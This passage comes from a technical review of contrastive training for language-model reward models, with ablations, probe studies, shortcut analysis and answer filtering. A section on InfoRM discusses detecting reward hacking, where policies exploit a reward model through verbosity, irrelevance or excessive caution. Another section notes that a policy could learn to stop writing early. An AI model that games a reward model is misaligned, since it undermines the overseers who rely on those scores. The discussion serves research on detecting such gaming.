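| Source and goal tokens from the last tenth | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.828 | 0 |
| Multilayer reward head | 0.832 | 0.693 | 0.827 | 0 |

These results again come from a single seed, and Nath and colleagues chose the main version's negatives and sampling times using these same test sets, which slightly favours that version. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore mean little.

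### Negatives from other problems

In the main version, the negative is a token from the rejected response to the same problem. When Nath and colleagues instead took goal states from arbitrary responses, AUROC on ASDiv fell to 0.723, compared with 0.829 for the ordinary loss and 0.854 for the main version. On GSM-Hard it fell to 0.716, compared with 0.768 for the ordinary loss. AUROC stayed above that of the ordinary loss only on MATH and SVAMP.

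Arbitrary negatives are probably too easy. A solution about doughnuts differs from one about apples in most of its words, so the model can separate them without checking any arithmetic. The training set covers 12,518 problems, and half of the responses are rejected. With uniform draws, about one negative in 25,000 would be a rejected solution to the same problem, or about ten in the whole training run.

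This explains why the gain disappears, but not why the model does worse than one trained without a contrastive loss. One likely reason is that half of the arbitrary responses are correct, so the loss pushes correct solutions to different problems apart, while a linear reward head needs them to have something in common. This would lower AUROC in particular, because AUROC compares solutions across problems.

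The paper describes this version inconsistently. In one passage, only the negative goal states come from arbitrary responses, but in another the positive ones do too. If both were arbitrary, the contrastive loss had no information about quality, and the result is weaker evidence about the choice of negatives.

In another version, Nath and colleagues averaged the positive goal states across each training batch, and separately averaged the negative ones. This kept about 70% of the main version's average gain across the seven test sets. The averages mix many problems but still separate preferred from rejected responses. So using bad solutions as negatives may matter more than taking them from the same problem as the positives.

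### Hard negatives

A hard negative is one the model has trouble telling apart from the positive. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how hard negatives affect reward models trained without human labels in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They split web text about mathematics into openings and continuations, then trained the models with the pairwise loss to score each opening's true continuation above the other continuations in the batch.

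The first version split the text only between sentences and discarded many passages, so each batch contained text from unrelated pages. When splits were allowed inside sentences, many items in a batch came from the same page and were harder to tell apart. A Llama 3.2 3B model gained 0.8 points on RewardBench 2 with the easier negatives and 7.7 points with the harder ones, which also raised its mathematics score by 16.1 points. The difference is large, but the harder negatives may not explain all of it, because splitting a sentence also changes what the model reads.

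Lee and colleagues, who label reasoning steps by contrasting the correct answer with wrong ones, varied the number of wrong answers. Using only the hardest wrong answer gave the best accuracy in mathematics. They suggest that additional wrong answers are easier or noisier and dilute the contrast. They still used four in their main experiments so that the labels would depend less on any one wrong answer.

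### Pulling together and pushing apart

Nath and colleagues keep both terms of the goal-conditioned loss, the pull and the push, in every ablation, so their results don't show how much each term contributes.

Two papers on training policies suggest that pulling good responses together may matter more than pushing good and bad ones apart. *Right Makes Might* reports an average of 41.7% on four sets of competition problems for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 49.7% with a loss that pulls the hidden states of correct solutions together. A loss that pushed correct and incorrect solutions apart gave 41.2%, and the two losses combined gave 42.3%, so adding the push removed nearly all of the gain. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning already separating correct solutions from incorrect ones. In a reward model, the pairwise loss already separates good responses from bad ones, so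 the push could be redundant there too.

These numbers are noisy, though. Each set of competition problems has only 30 to 45 questions. Pushing all solutions apart, whether correct or not, also beat ordinary training, with 45.3%, which is hard to explain if pulling correct solutions together also helps.

*CARFT* (2025), which adds a contrastive loss to the reinforcement fine-tuning of Code Llama 7B, reports a similar pattern on SVAMP. Its positive signal raised accuracy by 2.3 points over the baseline, and its negative signal raised it by 0.4 points. Training the mathematics reward model with each term separately would show whether it follows the same pattern.

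### Which tokens to compare

The main version picks goal tokens at random from the whole response. Later tokens reflect more of the response, so they might make better goals. Nath and colleagues tested this by taking goal tokens only from the last tenth. Most of the gain on GSM8K and MATH remained, but AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.729 on MAWPS and from 0.841 to 0.761 on SVAMP. The mean AUROC on the outside datasets was slightly lower than with the ordinary loss.

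When both the source and the goal came from the last tenth, the pattern reversed. AUROC on MATH fell to 0.643, not far above the result with the ordinary loss, while MAWPS recovered to 0.831. The fall on MATH makes sense because two tokens near the end follow almost the same text, so their hidden states are probably similar already and pulling them together teaches the model little. The loss also doesn't directly train states in the middle of a solution, where many errors occur.

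The drops in accuracy on the outside sets are harder to explain. Late tokens may carry more information about formatting than about correctness, as *Right Makes Might* found at the last token of a response. Its loss gave 41.0% there, slightly worse than ordinary training, and 49.7% at the token just before the final answer. But taking the source tokens from the end as well didn't hurt accuracy on MAWPS, as it should have if formatting were the problem for the reward model.

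Chance may explain much of the difference. Only 6.5% of MAWPS solutions are incorrect, so the AUROC there depends on relatively few examples, and each version is a separate training run. Random sampling had the best average and is a reasonable default, but these results are weak evidence that late goals generalise badly.

### Linear and multilayer reward heads

With a linear reward head, the similarity score is almost a rescaled version of the reward. A multilayer head loosens the link somewhat, as the correlations that Nath and colleagues measured on unfinished GSM8K solutions show:

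| Share of the solution read | Linear head | Multilayer head |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.983 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.986 | 0.908 |
| 60% | 0.988 | 0.921 |
| 80% | 0.988 | 0.915 |

The similarity score measures whether a response so far resembles good ones. With a linear head, the reward measures much the same thing, so an unfinished answer that is going well can score as high as a finished one. The contrastive loss encourages this by making early hidden states similar to later ones in the same response. If it succeeded completely, all the hidden states of a good response would point in the same direction, and that direction would not indicate how much was left to write.

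This helps discard bad solutions early, but it's a problem when completeness is part of quality. A story that breaks off in the middle could get a high score, and a policy trained on such scores might learn to stop early.

The multilayer head adds three fully connected layers before the final linear one. These layers have about 50 million weights in total, compared with 4,096 for the linear head, and they let the reward depend on features that have little effect on the similarity score. Based on the squared correlations, the similarity score accounts for 97% to 98% of the variation in reward with a linear head, and still accounts for 76% to 85% with a multilayer head.

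The multilayer head lowered AUROC from 0.708 to 0.693 on MATH, from 0.852 to 0.832 on GSM8K and from 0.819 to 0.780 on MAWPS, but raised it from 0.854 to 0.871 on ASDiv. It still did better than the ordinary loss on all seven sets, so the drops are modest.

The trade is rarely worth making for mathematics. Unfinished solutions usually lack a final answer, which a simple program can check for, and a system that filters partial solutions needs promising ones to score well. The multilayer head makes more sense for stories, reports and other open-ended writing, especially if the scores will train a policy. However, a long PPO run on mathematics showed no sign of this kind of exploitation.

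A lower correlation doesn't prove that the multilayer head gives unfinished responses lower scores. Developers could test this directly by cutting good responses short and comparing their scores with those of the full versions. They could also add shortened responses to the training data as rejected examples, but should probably leave them out of the contrastive loss. A shortened response has the same hidden states as the original up to the cut, so the loss would sometimes penalize two identical hidden states for being similar.

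### The weight of the contrastive loss

Nath and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for λ, the weight of the contrastive loss. They chose 0.5 because it gave the most stable training loss and the most stable rewards for preferred and rejected responses. They don't report the AUROC for the other two values.

It's unclear whether λ = 0.5 is the most accurate setting, or how much accuracy depends on λ. A weight of 0.1 might give most of the gain, or a small change from 0.5 might remove it. The conversation model also used a weight of 0.5, with different data, a different base model and a different learning rate.

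Results from other methods conflict. *Right Makes Might* found a very narrow useful range:

| Weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 0.0001 | 42.9% |
| 0.0005 | 43.8% |
| 0.001 | 49.7% |
| 0.005 | 40.4% |
| 0.01 | 35.9% (training diverged) |

Such a sharp peak may partly be luck, since most of the gain comes from doubling the weight from 0.0005 to 0.001. *CARFT*, by contrast, reports beating its baseline at every weight tested. Beigi and colleagues trained a network to detect reward hacking, and it was less accurate when the weight was either zero or large. The weights can't be transferred between methods because the losses have different scales.

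Neither stable training nor benchmark accuracy is a sufficient reason to choose a weight. Fan and colleagues tested a different added term, which penalises scores far from zero. The term made a small difference on RewardBench 2, where the gain was 7.7 points with it and 6.4 without it. But when they used the models to pick the best of several GSM8K solutions, the model without the term got worse as the number of samples grew, and eventually did worse than random choice. The model with the term improved and then levelled off. A useful sweep over λ would therefore report both AUROC and the accuracy of the top-ranked solution, with several seeds for each value.

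### Shortcuts from badly matched negatives

A contrastive loss can teach a model any difference between positives and negatives, including differences in length or style. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gives a formula for this. Its linear reward head used frozen features from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The positives were human-written image captions, and most of the negatives were altered versions of the same captions. For example, a red fence in a caption might become blue. The pairwise loss compared every original caption in a batch with every negative.

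The best possible score is the same kind of log ratio as for the pairwise loss in general. For a caption $y$ of an image $x$, the paper proves that it is

$$s^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\bar q(y \mid x)} + C$$

Here $p$ refers to the positives and $\bar q$ to the negatives, and $\beta$ and $C$ are constants. The proof assumes that the score can take any value, and it leaves out comparisons between a caption and its own altered version, which make up one in eight comparisons at the batch size used. A linear head can only approximate this score.

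Quality doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose 80% of positives and 20% of negatives are long, while 90% of positives and 70% of negatives are accurate. Suppose also that length and accuracy are independent and β is 1. Leaving out the constant, the scores are:

| Caption | From length | From accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| Long and inaccurate | 1.39 | −1.10 | 0.29 |
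| Short and accurate | −1.39 | 0.25 | −1.14 |
| Short and inaccurate | −1.39 | −1.10 | −2.49 |

A long, inaccurate caption scores higher than a short, accurate one, because length separates the two groups better than accuracy does.

#### Human and model captions

In one experiment, a reward head trained with human captions as positives and a model's captions of the same images as negatives chose the better response in only 36% of pairs on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. In all four tests where it picked among a model's captions, its choices mentioned objects missing from the image more often than random choices did. Even if human captions are usually better, the head had learned to distinguish human writing from model writing, which doesn't help when a model wrote both responses.

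This shortcut is not available in Nath and colleagues' mathematics data, because Mixtral wrote both the preferred and the rejected solutions, but the two could still differ in length and style. Incorrect solutions might be longer if the model tends to try again after a failed calculation. Comparing AUROC among solutions of similar length would show how much length contributes to the gain.

#### Captions of other images

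Using captions of other images as negatives leads to a different shortcut. A fully trained 2-billion-parameter model reached 99% accuracy on such pairs in training but only 55.9% on the benchmark, below the untrained model's 56.3%. With altered captions of the same image as negatives, it reached 58.2% on the benchmark.

This follows from the formula. Suppose 90% of captions are accurate, whatever their topic. Accurate captions are equally common among the positives and among negatives taken from other images, so accuracy cancels out of the ratio, and the best score depends only on whether the caption fits the topic of the image. Now suppose each negative is the original caption with one fact switched between right and wrong. The accurate version is the positive 90% of the time, so its best score is higher than the inaccurate version's by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

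Making the altered captions harder to detect had little effect by itself. The researchers changed one detail per caption, three details, or every detail they could (13.6 on average). With more changes, accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind rose from 82% to 97% and then to more than 99%, but accuracy on another benchmark, VL-RewardBench, was 70.9%, 71.3% and 70.7%. The number of changes seems to matter little as long as the negative describes the same image. Hard negatives may therefore help mainly because they match the positive in topic and style, which leaves the model fewer shortcuts to learn.

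#### Matching length

Positives and negatives need the same distribution of lengths for each kind of content, not just overall. Suppose half of the images are complex and half are simple. Among the positives, 80% of captions for complex images are long and 80% of captions for simple images are short. Among the negatives, these proportions are reversed. Half of the positives and half of the negatives are long, but for a complex image, a long caption is four times as common among positives as among negatives.

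About two thirds of the altered-caption pairs had equal lengths, and the negatives were about 5% shorter on average. Even so, the scores correlated with length at −0.57 for the 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 for the 8-billion one. In the benchmark's safety and bias category, where the results depend heavily on length, the smaller model got 99.8% of pairs right and the larger one 18.7%.

Tuning the training settings doesn't remove such problems. The researchers tried 540 combinations of learning rate, β and weight decay (which discourages large weights). All of them reached at least 99.5% accuracy on pairs like those in training, and picking the best combination changed benchmark accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

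Changing the negatives had a larger effect. The researchers collected outputs from the models whose captions and answers the reward head would later rank, used automatic checks to label them as correct or incorrect, and trained the head on pairs of correct and incorrect outputs. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the head trained on altered captions. But when it chose among 16 captions, the share of its choices that mentioned an object not in the image was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the models' default captions.

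## Observations of hidden states trained without a contrastive loss

A contrastive loss is useful only if it separates good responses from bad ones better than ordinary training already does. Several groups have found that models trained without one often have different hidden states for correct and incorrect solutions. Sometimes the average hidden state of past correct solutions is enough to pick better solutions. But part of the measured separation comes from the difficulty of the problem or the wording of the response, so the published figures overstate how much these models represent about quality.

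### Overlap in t-SNE plots

In Wang and colleagues' t-SNE plot for an ordinary reward model, preferred and rejected responses overlap heavily. They overlap less in a second plot, for a model trained with SimCSE. Wang and colleagues take the heavy overlap as a sign that the ordinary model misses subtle differences, but they compare the plots only by eye and don't measure the overlap.

t-SNE tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The nearest neighbour of a preferred response is often the rejected response to the same prompt, because the two share a topic and much of their wording. Suppose that topic moves responses by about 10 units in various directions, while quality moves them by 1 unit along a single direction. A linear reward head pointing along that direction could rank every pair correctly. In the plot, the two responses to each prompt would still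 land side by side, and the groups would look completely mixed.

Some overlap between preferred and rejected responses is also desirable, because a response is "preferred" only relative to one alternative and many of the labels are doubtful. A model that separated the two groups perfectly would probably have memorised the labels or learned a shortcut.

The reduced overlap with SimCSE is hard to interpret. SimCSE pushes all responses apart, whatever their labels, so the two responses to a prompt may just stop being each other's nearest neighbours. A linear classifier fitted to each model's full vectors and tested on new prompts would be much more informative than either plot.

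### Ranking solutions by distance to past successes

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, measured the separation in the full space. They studied language models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and used the hidden states of those models instead of a reward model's. Their method trains nothing:

1. For each solution, record the hidden states of every layer at the marker that opens the reasoning and at the marker that closes it.
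2. Subtract the first set from the second. This removes some of the information about the prompt and leaves the change that occurred during the reasoning.
3. Average these changes over 10,000 correct solutions to get a success centroid, and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get a failure centroid.
4. For a new solution, measure the distance to each centroid in every layer and average over the layers. The solution counts as correct if the success centroid is closer.
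5. To rank several solutions, sort them by their distance to the success centroid alone.

Suppose each change consisted of only two numbers, with a success centroid of (3, 1) and a failure centroid of (1, 2). A new solution with a change of (2.5, 1) is 0.5 from the success centroid and about 1.8 from the failure centroid, so the method classifies it as correct.

The success centroid is closely similar to the goal state that Nath and colleagues use, and both depend on good solutions to different problems resembling one another. If CLUE works, some of that resemblance exists without contrastive training.

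The labelled solutions came from MATH and from the 1983–2023 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition. Liang and colleagues then sampled 64 solutions to each problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | Test | Random solution | Vote among all 64 | CLUE's top choice | Vote among CLUE's top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
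| Nemotron 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Polaris 4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Polaris 4B | AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Polaris 4B | GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
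| DeepSeek 8B | GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 |

CLUE's top choice beats a random solution in eight of the nine rows. CLUE ranks solutions to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this. A vote among the top 16 is never worse than a vote among all 64, and it is better in seven rows. But the AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Three of the seven improvements amount to a single problem, and the largest to four.

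CLUE also did well at classifying single solutions from Nemotron, the weakest model. It correctly classified 80.9% of Nemotron's solutions to AIME 2024, while GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, correctly classified 58.6% when it judged only the text after the reasoning. CLUE's accuracy on Polaris's solutions was 81.1%, but about 79% of those solutions were correct, so approving all of them would have scored nearly as well. CLUE identified only 51.3% of the incorrect ones.

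The evidence from outside mathematics is weaker. On WebInstruct, a collection of questions from fields such as physics, law and finance, CLUE classified 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions correctly, even with centroids computed from that collection's own training questions. Always choosing the more common label would have been right 68% of the time, since the test solutions split 2,737 to 1,263.

Solution length could explain some of CLUE's success. Incorrect solutions from reasoning models tend to be longer, and the change in hidden states between the start and end of the reasoning may depend on how long the reasoning is. Liang and colleagues don't compare CLUE with a rule that prefers shorter solutions.

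They also measured the distance between the two centroids at each layer. It grew with depth and usually peaked in the final layers, which supports Nath and colleagues' choice to train on the last layer. However, the norms of hidden states usually grow with depth too, and this alone would increase the distance. Dividing the distance by the spread within each group would correct for that.

### Clusters of correct solutions to one problem

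The hidden states of correct solutions to the same problem can be very close together. In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to a GSM8K problem and took the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each. The 913 solutions that GPT-4o graded as correct were on average 0.249 from the centroid, and the 34 it graded as incorrect were on average 1.029 from it. If the vectors were scaled to length 1, as they are in the paper's main method, these distances correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.97 and 0.47 with the centroid.

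There are only 34 incorrect solutions, all to one easy problem, so they may contain only a few different mistakes. The other 53 solutions fell into neither group, presumably because GPT-4o gave them intermediate grades. Plots for larger Qwen models on other datasets look similar, but each also shows solutions to a single problem.

The result also follows partly from how the centroid is computed. The centroid summarises all the sampled solutions and gives less weight to outliers, so when 91% of the solutions are correct, it has to be near the correct ones. If 60% of the solutions instead made the same mistake, the centroid would probably be near those, and the correct ones would look like outliers. Distance from the centroid therefore works much like a majority vote, and the same paper uses it as a reward for reinforcement learning.

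In groups of eight solutions, the highest correlation the researchers found between the ranking by distance and the ranking by an external judge was 0.927.

*Right Makes Might* looked at ten solutions to each of 1,000 training problems. At the token just before the final answer, the hidden states of two correct solutions to a problem were usually more similar than those of a correct and an incorrect one. The paper reports an average similarity of about 0.84 between correct solutions at that token, and attributes it to the model being about to write the same number in each case. This kind of clustering wouldn't help a goal state that averages over thousands of problems with different answers.

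Both papers used Qwen3 models but report different results at the last token. *Silence the Judge* found its clearest clusters there, while *Right Makes Might* found that the similarities of correct and incorrect pairs overlapped, with no useful structure. The results may differ because one paper looked closely at a single problem while the other sampled a thousand, or because of what the models write after the answer.

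### Probes for correctness

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. It can find a useful direction even when the groups overlap in most dimensions, so it is a stricter baseline for a contrastive loss than a plot or a centroid. According to *Right Makes Might*, Jizhou Guo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a linear probe can predict reward nearly as well as a full reward model.

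Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the intermediate answers that reasoning models reach before their final one. They split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each part and check it. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part. The probe could have a small hidden layer, but a linear one was often good enough.

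The table shows the AUROC for an 8B Llama model that learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH, but probes trained on mathematics do little better than chance on logic questions. Even a probe trained on logic questions reaches only 0.67 on them, so the model may represent correctness less clearly for logic than for mathematics. A probe's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same direction would identify good answers to other kinds of questions.

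Some of the information is present before the model reaches an answer. On MATH, a probe was about 65% accurate after the first tenth of a part, about 69% accurate halfway through and 79% accurate at the end. The researchers used such probes to stop the reasoning early.

The same kind of probe did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which hadn't been trained on long reasoning. Nath and colleagues built their reward models on this older type of model, which may have left more room for improvement. A reward model based on a current reasoning model might start with better-separated hidden states and gain less from the contrastive loss.

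Most of the models with successful probes in this study were trained by imitation, so their hidden states did contain information about wrongness. This complicates an explanation in CLUE. Liang and colleagues found that their method hardly helped two models trained only to imitate worked solutions, and they suggest that such models never learn to represent wrongness because they get no feedback on errors. Averaging hidden states into two centroids may just be a poor way to extract the information. The comparison in CLUE also comes from AIME 2024, where the differences amount to only about one problem.

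### Difficulty and wording as alternative explanations

Most of these probe results pool solutions to different problems, so they may partly reflect difficulty, like the AUROCs of Nath and colleagues. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the effect:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

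Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem. With one solution per problem, as in their main comparison, λ is 0. It stays small even with several solutions per problem. Suppose there are 100 problems with ten solutions each, five of them correct. Each problem has 25 correct-incorrect pairs, so 2,500 of the 250,000 possible pairs come from the same problem, and λ is 1%. Going from random guessing to perfect ranking within problems would then raise pooled AUROC by only half a percentage point.

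Bulut measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. He scored each of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the share of the other solutions to the same problem that were correct. This score uses no information about the solution itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873. He also reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems, which is no better than guessing.

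These results concern the start of a solution, when there is little to judge. They don't rule out useful information later, and CLUE's rankings within problems suggest there is some. Bulut's own test on two small models was also too small to be conclusive. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC by 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.054 to +0.167.

A probe's accuracy may also come from the wording of the text, which a program could read without the hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a probe should have to beat a classifier given only features of the prompt, such as its length, topic and keywords, and that researchers usually omit this control. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) applied a similar control to answers in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* and found that, when models generated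 text in the usual way, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on the hidden states.

A controlled test gave a different result. A 0.6B model had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that measured word overlap. The probe worked even when the invalid conclusion contained the same words in a different order, so word overlap can't explain all of the result.

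Most of this information was also in the model's output. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.89, but "yes" always scored higher, so the model always answered "yes". At 8B, the probe's advantage over this difference was less than 0.01. The equivalent output in a reward model is the reward, so separation in the hidden states is most interesting when it exceeds the separation in the reward.

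Only a few studies control for both difficulty and wording, and their results conflict. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, before either had stated its result. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.74 on 73 pairs, but a classifier based on word frequencies did equally well. By contrast, *ROM* (2026) found that the hidden states of Qwen3 8B distinguished correct from incorrect endings of solutions, while a classifier using only the words performed close to chance. Hidden states may add the most information once a solution has reached its answer, because word counts are usually not enough to judge whether a number is correct.

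### Reward hacking as an outlier

Separation can also help detect responses that exploit a reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that such responses lie far from normal ones, but only in the hidden states of a modified reward model called InfoRM. Its training uses the pairwise loss and a penalty on information:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \beta \sum_{\text{both responses}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

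InfoRM compresses each prompt-response pair $x$ into a vector $s$ with random noise, then computes the score from $s$. A penalty pulls the distribution of $s$ towards the same standard normal distribution for every input. Keeping information that distinguishes one response from another increases this penalty, so the model tends to keep only what helps it predict preferences. The loss has no term that directly pulls good responses together.

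Miao and colleagues then trained policies with reinforcement learning and compared their responses with those from before this training. They measured how unusual a response was by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the mean of the earlier responses and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose the earlier responses have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A response 5 units from the mean in the first direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, while a response 1 unit from the mean in the second has a distance of 10. By ordinary distance, the first response would be more unusual.

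Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other responses from the same policies. In a comparison on one model and dataset, the two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses. The similarity score of Nath and colleagues is also a cosine, so it could miss a small shift in a direction that normally hardly varies.

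An ordinary reward model's hidden states were more dispersed than InfoRM's, and its outliers were not reliably cases of reward hacking. The training objective therefore seems to affect whether reward hacking shows up as outliers, though a penalty on information was enough to produce this separation without a contrastive loss. InfoRM also scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher than the ordinary model on RewardBench, depending on the language model, but the two were about equal on most tests from the same source as the training data.

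The labels limit what we can conclude from the outliers. Miao and colleagues told GPT-4 to look for excessive caution, irrelevant answers, and wordy or repetitive text. These traits are easy to see and rare in the earlier responses, so responses with them would be unusual by many measures. If a policy exploited the reward model with fluent, ordinary-looking errors, its responses might not be outliers, and GPT-4 might not label them as reward hacking.

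## Experiments on filtering outputs

Filtering discards sampled solutions that look wrong, then takes a majority vote among the rest. If it works on unfinished solutions, it also saves the compute needed to finish the discarded ones. Nath and colleagues filtered solutions by similarity score, which made the vote more accurate on GSM8K and MATH. But a vote among the solutions with the highest ordinary rewards from the same model is just as accurate, so the filter's distinct benefit is that it can stop bad solutions early. Work from 2025 and 2026 tests early stopping more directly, mostly without a contrastive loss.

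### The similarity filter

The experiment used the mathematics reward model and 50 sampled solutions to each problem. It had three steps:

1. Compute the similarity score of every token in a solution.
2. Discard the solution if any token scores below zero.
3. Take a majority vote among the solutions that remain.

| | GSM8K, all 50 | GSM8K, filtered | MATH, all 50 | MATH, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
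| Vote accuracy | 84.8% | 86.0% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| Share of solutions correct | 74.9% | 84.0% | 40.2% | 52.0% |
| Solutions discarded | – | 35.9% | – | 65.6% |
| Tokens saved | – | 25.5% | – | 55.6% |

The gain on MATH amounts to about 200 of its 5,000 test problems.

A solution is discarded if even one token scores below zero, so longer solutions are more likely to be discarded. If each token of a correct solution had an independent 0.2% chance of scoring below zero, a 100-token solution would pass 82% of the time and a 500-token solution only 37% of the time. Real token scores aren't independent, but the rule probably still discards correct solutions more often when the problem is difficult, because those solutions tend to be long. It also discards solutions in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, as current reasoning models often do.

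Nath and colleagues show examples in which the score drops at the error. In one, the solution multiplies the price of a dozen doughnuts by the number of doughnuts in a dozen. In another, 20% of a dance class takes contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students take jazz, but the solution adds the two percentages. They also show two examples in which the scores are noisy and don't locate the error. They don't report how often the score drops at the error.

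### How many correct solutions the filter loses

The averages in the table are enough for a rough estimate of what the filter discards from 50 solutions:

| | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 37 | 27 | 72% |
| GSM8K, wrong | 13 | 5 | 41% |
| MATH, correct | 20 | 9 | 44% |
| MATH, wrong | 30 | 8 | 28% |

On MATH, the filter discards roughly 11 of 20 correct solutions and about 22 of 30 wrong ones. These numbers are approximate because they come from applying averages over thousands of problems to one typical problem.

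Some of the rise in the share of correct solutions may come from discarding more solutions to hard problems than to easy ones. That wouldn't improve the vote on any problem, so the four-point gain on MATH shows that the filter also separates good solutions from bad ones within a problem.

### Why the vote can still improve

To win a vote, the correct answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer. Suppose 15 of 50 solutions reach the correct answer, 18 reach the same wrong answer and the other 17 are scattered among other answers. Without filtering, the wrong answer wins 18 to 15. If the filter keeps solutions at the average rates for MATH, about 7 correct solutions and 5 with the leading wrong answer remain, so the correct answer wins. At these rates, the correct answer wins on average if it starts with at least 62% as many votes as the most common wrong answer.

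The filter does harm when the most common wrong answer comes from a tempting mistake, because solutions with that mistake may look good and pass more often than other wrong ones. Suppose 18 solutions give the correct answer and 15 give the most common wrong one. If the filter keeps 44% of the 18 but 60% of the 15, about 8 correct and 9 wrong solutions remain, so the wrong answer wins the vote. The filter can also remove rare correct solutions. If only three of the 50 solutions are correct and each independently has a 44% chance of passing, the filter removes all three about 17% of the time.

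Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, proved that a filter never turns a correct vote into a wrong one if it rejects only answers that break a condition every correct answer must meet. They tested this on a word-sorting task, where a program can reject any answer that doesn't contain exactly the given words. On 384 inputs, the filter raised the accuracy of the vote from 74.2% to 92.2%, correcting 69 answers and spoiling none. The guarantee doesn't apply to the similarity filter because it rejects many correct solutions.

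The distribution of wrong answers matters as much as their number. Li and Li give an example with 16 samples, each with a 30% chance of being correct, a 60% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance of giving no answer. If every wrong sample gives the same answer, the vote is correct 7.4% of the time. If the wrong samples are spread evenly over 32 answers, the vote is correct 88.7% of the time. So a filter that removes scattered errors but leaves the most common one does little to improve the vote.

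Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem either. Llama 3 70B wrote at least one correct solution to 80.0% of MATH problems with 16 samples per problem and to 95.2% with 1,024, but the accuracy of the vote stayed near 60%. Using the additional correct solutions requires a way to judge quality, such as a filter or a ranking.

### Comparison with ranking by reward

The same model's ordinary reward works about as well as the filter. A vote among the five solutions with the highest reward reached 59.7% on MATH and 86.2% on GSM8K, compared with 59.6% and 86.0% for the filter. This is expected because the similarity score closely follows the reward when the reward head is linear.

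The filter therefore adds no accuracy beyond what the reward already provides, but it can act before a solution is complete. A system has to finish all 50 solutions to find the top five, whereas the filter can stop a solution at its first negative token.

Nath and colleagues compare the filter only with an unfiltered vote. They don't apply the filter to the hidden states of the reward model trained with the ordinary loss, so the experiment can't show whether filtering requires contrastive training. CLUE, which requires no training, also improved votes.

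### What early stopping would save

The 50 solutions existed before the experiment, so Nath and colleagues estimated how many tokens stopping early would save by counting those after the first negative score in each discarded solution. The accuracy figures should also hold in a live system, because the decision to stop depends only on text the model has already written.

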